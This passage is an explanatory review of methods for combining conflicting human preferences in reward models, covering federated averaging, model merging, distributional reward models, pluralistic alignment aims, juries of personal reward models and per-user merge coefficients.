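Kim and colleagues then changed the sampling so that each round included one client from every group and a fifth client chosen at random. Accuracy after ten local steps rose to 92.35%, with every group above 90%. Before local training, however, average accuracy across clients was only 54.95%, lower than with ordinary sampling, because the averaged model matched the majority's preferences less often.

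In practice, the groups aren't known to the server. The researchers' method, FedGD, finds them by keeping several trial models and grouping clients by which model best fits their data. Halfway through training, it fixes the groups and discards the trial models. It then trains a new model, sampling the groups equally and giving each group's average the same weight. With four trial models, it recovered the four groups exactly. With only two, it separated the elementary clients from the PhD-level ones and still reached 91.0% after ten local steps. Two clusters were enough because the clients were unevenly divided only by level.

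Training for 400 rounds instead of 200 made the imbalance much less harmful. Ordinary parameter averaging reached 90.55% after ten local steps, close to FedGD's 92.35%, and both reached about 93.8% after 80. Before local training, the ordinary averaged model's average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 55.6% with the longer training, so it fit the majority less closely. But this comparison used one random seed and gives only averages over clients. Since two runs with equal groups produced models that fit different groups better, a single run is weak evidence about which group a longer-trained model would fit better.

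Averaging hundreds of times also differs from merging once. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, each client trained for only 30 steps before the server averaged the models again, which kept their parameters close. In a one-off merge, the models train separately for much longer, which made Kozodoi and colleagues' experts merge worse. The four separate group models in the 2026 study could have been used for a one-off merge of conflicting groups, but the study doesn't report one.

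The simulated clients are also simplified, since everyone in a group follows the same rule. A pretrained language model can probably recognize humor already, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when only some groups' models learn a feature.

### Annotators who mostly agree

Kim and colleagues also used comparisons of Reddit post summaries by 34 real annotators. The 144,502 comparisons are unevenly divided among the annotators, and nobody knows what preference groups exist, if any. The table shows accuracy before and after 240 steps of local training for three language models.

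| Training method | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator alone | 51.24% → 54.59% | 49.59% → 61.12% | 58.53% → 67.71% |
| Pooled training | 58.06% → 61.00% | 63.71% → 64.53% | 64.65% → 66.41% |
| Parameter averaging | 60.82% → 63.00% | 67.88% → 68.53% | 71.29% → 71.47% |
| FedGD | 60.59% → 64.41% | 68.65% → 70.29% | 70.29% → 72.35% |

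Parameter averaging beat pooled training with all three models, even before local training. FedGD scored highest at the end, but by less than two points. Its lead with the smallest model, 1.41 points, amounts to 24 of the 1,700 test comparisons (50 per annotator).

These results are encouraging for parameter averaging, but they are a weak test of how it handles conflict. If the annotators had been evenly split on most pairs, no single model could have matched them 71% of the time. Wu and colleagues, who used the same source of comparisons, note that its labelers met occasionally to reach a consensus. Averaging their models is therefore closer to combining several attempts at the same task than to reconciling conflicting preferences.

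### Merging models for gender and race subgroups

The best evidence on merging models for demographic groups comes from a task with correct answers. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) used 6,898 short posts, each labeled as hate speech or not and assigned to a gender or racial category. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's LLaMA2-7B on the posts in each category, merged the copies once, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned on all the posts.

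The experiments measured two kinds of unfairness, differences between categories in how often the model flagged posts and in its error rates. Merging caused no consistent loss of fairness. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on all the posts, it improved fairness for five of seven gender categories and three of eight racial ones, while accuracy stayed similar. Some categories had few posts (59 for "other" genders, compared with 2,057 for women), so their results are probably noisy.

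The merge also gave each update much more weight than an average would, because task arithmetic adds the updates together. For the seven gender categories, each update had a coefficient of 0.8, whereas a plain average would use one seventh, or about 0.14. When the researchers varied the coefficient, accuracy peaked at around 0.2, but the differences between categories were larger there and declined only above about 0.3. A plain average would therefore fall in the less fair part of the range. The paper also derives a limit on unfairness, but it assumes that a balanced merge flags posts from all categories equally often.

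In another test, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues added a single category's update to the model fine-tuned on all the posts. The update for men reduced both kinds of unfairness. The update for women raised accuracy on posts about trans women but tended to make the fairness measures worse for men. The update for Native Americans left accuracy unchanged and increased unfairness. Strengthening one group's contribution can therefore make the model worse for another group, even when the labels are correct.

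The main difference from conflicting preferences is that merging can help every category. The categories describe the posts, not the people who judged them, so the separate models learn the same concept from different examples. Suppose one model is right about 90% of posts in its own category and 80% of those in another, and a second model does the reverse. A merged model that is right about 90% of both is as accurate on each category as that category's own model. If two labeler groups want opposite answers, any gain for one on the disputed pairs is a loss for the other.

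People disagree about what counts as hate speech, but the study assigned each post one of two labels before training, so the merge did not involve those disagreements.

### Clustering clients before averaging

A developer can also avoid averaging the models of people who disagree. In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed FedBiscuit, which sorts clients into clusters with similar preferences and averages parameters only within each cluster. For each pair of answers, every cluster's model picks the better one, and the policy trains on the majority's choice.

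The clusters have to be nearly equal in size, so each cluster's vote represents about the same number of clients. This resembles one person, one vote, but it leaves small groups without a cluster of their own. With 40 clients in four clusters, a group of five has to share its cluster with five other clients, and the cluster may still lose the vote.

Wu and colleagues' 2024 results were mixed. They trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts and had another language model compare its summaries with human ones. When the cluster models were based on Gemma-2B, using three clusters raised the policy's win rate from 77.34% to 83.81%. With a smaller Qwen model, using three clusters lowered it from 86.69% to 78.45%. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on this task to the labelers' efforts to reach a consensus, which left little disagreement for clustering to handle. They measured the overall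 quality of the answers and did not report whether any group of clients was better served.

In their 2026 comparison, Kim and colleagues dropped the vote and let each client use the cluster model that fit its data best. With four clusters and 400 rounds, the results on the simulated clients were:

| Average accuracy across clients | Equal groups, before local training | Equal groups, after ten local steps | Unequal groups, before local training | Unequal groups, after ten local steps |
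|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 68.80% | 66.90% | 78.45% | 77.85% |
| Parameter averaging | 50.35% | 92.45% | 55.60% | 90.55% |

FedBiscuit was clearly better for clients who did no local training, but clearly worse for those who did. On the real annotators, its score fell from 59.12% to 57.06% during local training, ending below even pooled training.

FedBiscuit's cluster models may have learned too slowly. When a client takes part in a round, its update to the cluster's model is weighted by its share of all the clients' data. If one of 40 clients with equal amounts of data takes part, the cluster's model moves only 2.5% of the way toward that client's newly trained parameters. Clustering itself was probably not the main problem, since separate models for the true groups scored about 92% without any local training.

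### Telling the model whose preferences to predict

Groups that disagree can share averaged parameters if the model also receives information about whose preferences to predict. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trained a model to predict how different groups would answer questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. Before each prediction, the model receives some of the group's answers to other questions. The groups train the model together by federated averaging.

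On groups left out of training, the averaged model scored about 4% higher than a centrally trained one. Both had a fairness index close to 1, calculated with the formula Srewa and colleagues used in their later experiment on countries. A value close to 1 is weak evidence that groups scored equally, because the index would still be 0.99 if the standard deviation of their scores were 10% of the mean. Srewa and colleagues also report that averaging converged 46% faster, but they measure this in rounds, not passes over the data. The averaged model needed 634 rounds with six passes over each group's data, or 3,804 passes, while central training needed 1,180.

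This experiment comes closest to merging models across real demographic groups, but it removes most of the conflict by giving the model examples of each group's answers. The model can then predict a religious preference for one group and a secular one for another. A merged reward model that sees only the prompt and the reply has to give that reply the same score for both groups.

In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues used this kind of predictor to give each group its own reward, then combined the rewards to train a policy. Giving more weight to groups with low past rewards raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with a plain average. They also judged the policy against the predictor's outputs. If averaging the predictor's parameters had made it misrepresent a minority, the policy could have scored well for that minority while giving answers its members didn't want.

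## Representing disagreement instead of averaging it

Like pooled training, merging can give the religious and secular replies the same score when nobody minds which one a bereaved user receives, and also when labelers are evenly split. In the first case, the chatbot can give either reply. In the second, it might do better to ask about the user's faith or offer both kinds of comfort, but the developer can't tell from the score which case applies.

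### How reward models score contested answers

When people disagree about which of two answers is better, reward models often still score one clearly higher. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several labelers judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labelers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Labelers disagreed more than slightly about the better answer on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

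Most of these disagreements came from taste or unclear prompts. In the samples the researchers read by hand, length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting contributed to 20% and 32%. Mistakes in an answer, which labelers can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. The data are therefore better evidence about everyday differences in taste than about conflicts between cultures.

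The researchers then trained reward models on these datasets. One of them learned to predict a single combined rating for each answer in HelpSteer2, on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by the following amounts:

| Labelers' view of the pair | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 1.34 |
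| Any real disagreement | 1.22 |
| Agreed that the answers were about equal | 0.86 |

The difference was almost as large for strong disagreement as for agreement. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favor one side of a dispute nearly as strongly as it learns to avoid an answer everyone dislikes.

Training on every labeler's rating made all the score differences smaller, but they still did not reveal which pairs people disagreed about. If a small difference were a sign of disagreement, a strongly contested pair would have a smaller difference than an agreed one more than half the time. For the single-score models, including two large and highly rated ones, this happened only 40–49% of the time. A likely reason is that reward models generalize. A model that has learned that longer answers usually win will give the longer answer a clearly higher score even on a prompt where people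 disagree about length.

Language models that act as judges in chatbot evaluations have the same problem. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner for 74% of the response pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who connected pooled training to the Borda count, also proposed an alternative called distributional preference learning. The reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer, representing the different scores that different people would give it. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and assumes that people's scores follow a normal curve. The predicted probability that a labeler prefers A to B is then

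P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below t. As with the Bradley–Terry model, training fits these probabilities to the labelers' choices.

Two replies with the same mean split the vote evenly regardless of their spreads, so the model has to learn the spreads from comparisons with other replies. Suppose a brief condolence and a religious reply both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Against a poor reply with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the condolence wins 92% of the time and the religious reply 74%, because some people like the religious reply even less than the poor one. Against an excellent reply with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the condolence wins 8% of the time and the religious reply 26%. The model can therefore learn that a reply has a wide spread if it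 loses to poor replies and beats excellent ones more often than a reply with the same mean and a narrower spread would.

A second version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. It can represent two opposed camps, which a single normal curve cannot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on simulated choices among numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued a number below 0.8 at the number itself. From 0.8 upward, half the people valued a number at twice its size and the other half valued it at zero. The mean value equals the number in both ranges, so an average would not reveal the disagreement, but the method predicted a wide spread of values only above 0.8.

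They then used a dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement about the same answer. With the normal-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for both together. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so an r² value means little on its own. But a developer could calculate it for each labeler group and for the groups combined, and treat a large drop as a warning against merging.

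The method is less reliable at spotting individual disagreements. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the normal-curve version picked out contested pairs 55–57% of the time and predicted preferences less well than ordinary reward models. Their improved versions, which also learned from ties and from how strongly each labeler preferred an answer, reached 58–65%. That is too unreliable to decide automatically which questions need special treatment, but it could help people find cases to examine. Of the 50 prompts their model rated most divisive in one benchmark, 21 involved disagreement about whether the chatbot should comply or refuse.

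A developer who knows the spread of an answer's possible scores still needs a rule for using it. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the value it would exceed 99% of the time, so a small chance of a very low score counts heavily. They tested this on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of these prompts, and the cautious rule cut this to 13.4%. The rule also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

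This rule resembles maximin, since an answer that a few people hate will lose. In the bereavement example, it would favor the brief condolence over both the religious and the secular reply. That may be a good choice, but the rule still produces a single ranking for everyone. The spread also doesn't show who holds which view, so the chatbot can't use it to choose a reply for a particular user.

### Three kinds of pluralism

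*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three goals a developer could pursue instead of one ranking. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Steerable pluralism means the chatbot can faithfully adopt a chosen perspective, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. Distributional pluralism means the chatbot gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

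| Aim | What a bereaved user receives | What someone has to decide | Can one averaged reward model serve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Both religious and secular comfort | Which answers are reasonable | Yes, if the groups like such replies enough |
| Steerable | Comfort that fits the user's stated outlook | Which outlooks users may choose | Only if the model also receives the outlook |
| Distributional | A religious reply as often as the population would give one | Which population to match | Not in general |

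An averaged model can serve the Overton aim because a single reply that covers several views can get the highest score. Suppose the religious group scores the religious, mixed and secular replies as 2, 1.2 and 0, and the secular group scores them as 0, 1.2 and 2. The mixed reply then has the highest mean, 1.2 against 1 for each of the others. If each group gave it only 0.8, it would have the lowest mean.

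Some evidence suggests that ordinary alignment training already moves models this way. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 on contested yes-or-no questions and found that the aligned version presented both sides much more often than the original. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to cover several perspectives. Using separate models for different communities isn't always better. On the health questions in *VITAL* (2025), a single prompted model covered more of the relevant values than a system combining a main model with community-specific ones.

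However, Sorensen and colleagues warn that the Overton approach can create a false balance between well-supported and poorly supported views. A person in mourning may also not want a survey of opinions.

A plain merge doesn't provide enough information for steering, so the developer has to either add the user's outlook to the model's input, much as *PluralLLM* did with each group's answers to other questions, or keep separate models.

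Distributional pluralism is the hardest kind for an averaged model to achieve because averaging rewards is different from averaging the shares of people who prefer each reply. Suppose 99% of one group prefer the religious reply and 75% of an equally large group prefer the secular one. Overall, 62% prefer the religious reply. The groups' reward differences, religious minus secular, are 4.6 and −1.1, with a mean of about 1.75. If the two replies start out equally likely, a policy trained on this mean at β = 1 gives the religious reply 85% of the time, and stronger training pushes this toward 100%.

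Sorensen and colleagues also found that alignment training tends to move language models' answers away from the distribution of human answers. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from US respondents' answers to survey questions rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after it, where 0 means the distributions are identical. For comparison, the distance between US and Japanese respondents was 0.26. Nearly every model tested showed the same pattern, though the models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions were multiple-choice.

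Progress on one aim can work against another. The aligned Llama 2 presented both sides more often, but its answers varied less when researchers asked it the same question repeatedly.

### A few reward models that disagree as people do

One way to preserve disagreement is to keep several reward models and have each one rank every pair of answers. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each model a weight and call the set pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the models that favor an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer the religious reply, models with a total weight of 0.6 should score it higher. The calibration error is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs.

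Only the order in which each model ranks the answers matters, so a model with a larger reward scale has no extra influence. The developer also doesn't need to define labeler groups or know who gave which label. But the method requires several labelers per pair, which many datasets lack.

The set of reward models can be small. If we choose k people at random and have a perfect reward model for each, the expected squared error on a pair that splits the population into shares p and 1 − p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that is at most 0.01, however large the population is. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with known shares.

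Since nobody has perfect models of individual people, the developer trains the reward models one at a time. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a religious reply and 40% prefer a secular one, and the first model favors the religious reply. That reply then gets all of the vote, 40 percentage points too much, so training pushes the second model toward the secular reply. The developer then adjusts the models' weights to match the labelers' shares as closely as possible, here 0.6 and 0.4. A third model is trained on the remaining error, and so on.

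On four preference datasets, sets of two to four models had lower error than any single model that casts an all-or-nothing vote could achieve. Adding more than about six models helped little. The comparison favors the sets, since a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split. But a policy strongly optimized for that model's scores would give nearly everyone the religious reply, while training a separate policy on each model in the set would preserve both kinds of reply.

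These policies can serve any of the three aims. The chatbot can show replies from all of them, use the one that fits the user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights.

The main weakness of the approach is that the share of people who prefer each response in a pair doesn't show which preferences go together. Suppose half the population is religious and wants long replies, while the other half is secular and wants short ones. A set of two models, one favoring short religious replies and the other long secular ones, could match a 50–50 split on every pair, yet neither model would suit anyone. Recording which labeler gave which label would expose the mismatch.

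Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove models that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. This protects users from extreme views but could also remove the only model that represents a small minority.

### Personal rewards from shared components

If the data do record who gave each label, a developer can model individuals. Training a full reward model for each person would take too much data, so Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, build all the personal rewards from a few shared components. Each component is a learned function that scores answers, and each person i has a weight for every component. With two components,

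rᵢ(answer) = wᵢ₁ × R₁(answer) + wᵢ₂ × R₂(answer).

The developer first trains the components and everyone's weights together. For a new user, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only that user's weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a new reward model.

This approach avoids assigning people to demographic groups and gives each person equal influence on the components. The training loss averages over each person's comparisons before summing across people, so someone who labeled 50 pairs counts no more than someone who labeled 20. Because the components are fixed after training, this is the linear case, in which averaging people's weights is the same as averaging their rewards.

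The components still limit whose preferences the system can represent. If hardly anyone in the original data cared about a mourning custom, there may be no component for it, and no choice of weights can express that preference. Bose and colleagues also require the weights to be at least 0 and add up to 1. A user can therefore ignore a component but can't reverse it, so religious and secular users would need components that point in opposite directions.

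### A jury of reward models

Personal reward models can also make a collective decision by voting. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a three-stage pipeline. First, the developer learns shared components and each person's weights on them, as in *LoRe*. Then a language model writes several candidate answers to each incoming question, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule selects one. Later, as values change, the developer asks new people a small set of questions, uses their answers to fit their weights on the existing components, and adds their reward models to the jury.

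Freedman's main voting rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer that the fewest jurors rank first. One advantage is that adding a near-copy of an answer does not change the result if every juror ranks the two next to each other.

Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each person had weights for six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority, which Freedman set to reflect broad assumptions about each period. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted reward models ranked 86–91% of answer pairs in the same order as the person's true weights. Juries of 30 then voted on answers to three questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

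The four voting rules tested chose the same answer in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed centuries. On gender equality and marriage, instant-runoff and plurality voting most often selected the answer that the 16th-century jury preferred, while Borda and Copeland selected the 20th-century jury's favorite. None of the rules selected the 21st-century jury's favorite on either question. The results illustrate why the voting rule matters most when jurors disagree, but they cover only three questions and the jurors are invented, so they can't show how often this would happen with real labelers.

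Keeping a jury up to date involves another trade-off. If the distribution of values shifts by at most δ per period and the jury includes people from the last five periods, the average lag adds at most 2δ to the distance between the jury and the current population. A shorter window reduces this lag but leaves fewer jurors to represent the population.

Unlike with a merge, anyone with access can see how each juror voted and recalculate the result under another rule. A developer could do this with group models too, if the models remain separate.

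### Merge coefficients for each user

Parameter averaging can also personalize a model. The developer trains one model for each quality, such as brevity or warmth, and merges them with different coefficients for each user, as *Rewarded soups* suggested. The average then combines only what one person wants, so no other person's preferences outweigh theirs. But the merged model still has to make the trade-off that the coefficients represent, and someone has to find the right coefficients for each user. Two studies from September 2026 tested both on policies, not reward models.

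Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained models at six settings between full weight on harmlessness and full weight on helpfulness. For settings in between, they merged the two nearest models and compared the result with a model trained directly at that setting. They also tried using the nearest existing model without merging.

The merged models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 points in helpfulness and 1.18 in harmlessness, on the scales of the reward models that scored them. For the nearest existing model, the differences were 1.06 and 2.32. Merging therefore approximated direct training better overall, but its helpfulness score was far off at the setting with 90% of the weight on helpfulness. The test was also easy, since each merge combined neighboring settings. It used one training run per model and does not show how well merging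 the two extremes would work.

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested when a dial is needed. For each pair of objectives, they measured how often the answer that people rated higher on one objective was rated lower on the other. Helpfulness and correctness conflicted on only 2.7% of answer pairs, and training improved both at every setting. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77.4%, and training mostly improved one at the expense of the other. The measure was less informative on a dataset with AI-written ratings, where long and repetitive answers distorted the scores. A developer could calculate this conflict rate for two labeler groups before deciding whether they need separate models.

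*The Missing Coefficients* tested whether a user's comparisons can supply the merge coefficients. Its method starts by assuming equal weights for all qualities, updates them after each user's choices, and uses the resulting average estimate as the coefficients. The model libraries were large, with 29 specialized models for summarizing radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories. After 100 comparisons per simulated user, the same kind of simulated user judged the results:

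| Task | Wins against an equal merge | Wins against a merge with best-fitting weights | Wins against a model trained for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 91.7% | 28.4% | 37.9% |
| Image captions | 77.1% | 44.7% | 7.9% |
| Stories | 64.3% | 43.4% | 36.1% |

The inferred coefficients were clearly better than equal ones, and even ten comparisons helped. But users usually preferred the merge whose coefficients fit their choices best, without an initial assumption of equal coefficients. The main advantage of that assumption was that the coefficients varied less between samples of comparisons. Training a separate model for each user also gave better results at this stage, although it takes much more computing.

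A more basic difficulty is that accurate preference weights are not necessarily the best merge coefficients. The paper's proof that its merge is optimal assumes they are. This assumption fails in the simplified case in *Rewarded soups*, where a person who weighs two rewards equally should merge the models 80–20. The paper's evidence also comes mostly from language models simulating users, with only a small check by one human annotator.

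### What people cannot choose separately

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that developers should personalize models by default, because users with unusual tastes get better answers and users with common tastes lose nothing. The paper cites gains of 15–30% from personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. It also argues that letting people define what they want respects their autonomy more than giving everyone the same dominant style.

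The argument is convincing for length, tone and technical detail. It is weaker for questions of value, because a chatbot that knows what a user believes can keep confirming those beliefs. The paper discusses filter bubbles, in which people rarely meet opposing views, and value lock-in, in which a system satisfies current preferences so well that users stop reconsidering them. A detailed profile could also help a company manipulate its users. If every user has a different model, outsiders will find it harder to check whether the company treats people fairly.

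The reply is that aggregated models also narrow opinion. The paper cites a study in which extensive use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. This is a fair point against treating one shared model as the safe default, but it doesn't make filter bubbles less harmful. Halpern and colleagues see the danger of filter bubbles as one reason to offer a few reward models instead of one per person.

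The paper's own solution is to personalize within limits. Users may freely choose style and level of detail, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone. Common limits are needed because some answers affect people other than the user. For example, a person who wants help harassing a neighbor can't set their own safety limit, because the neighbor has an interest in it too.

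But people disagree about these limits as well. Of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified in MultiPref, 16% involved refusals on safety grounds. Suppose three groups of equal size rate how much detail about sedatives a chatbot should give someone who can't sleep after a death. On a scale from 0 to 10, they choose 2, 3 and 10. The mean is 5, the median is 3, and the strictest limit is 2. If all users must have the same limit, personalization can't settle this, so the developer needs an aggregation rule.

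Someone also has to make other common choices that are easier to overlook, such as which answers are reasonable enough for an Overton reply, which population a distributional model should match, and who sits on a jury. A new user who has not yet compared any answers also needs a default model. *The Missing Coefficients* uses the equal merge as that default, so it still relies on parameter averaging for the people the developer knows least about.

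There are far fewer common limits and defaults than individual answers for a reward model to score, so it is practical to ask people about them directly, publish the options and settle each limit or default with a stated rule. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* similarly recommends setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest. Merging the groups' reward models would also produce a limit on advice about sedatives, but nobody would have proposed that limit, and the developer might not know what it was until someone tested the chatbot.
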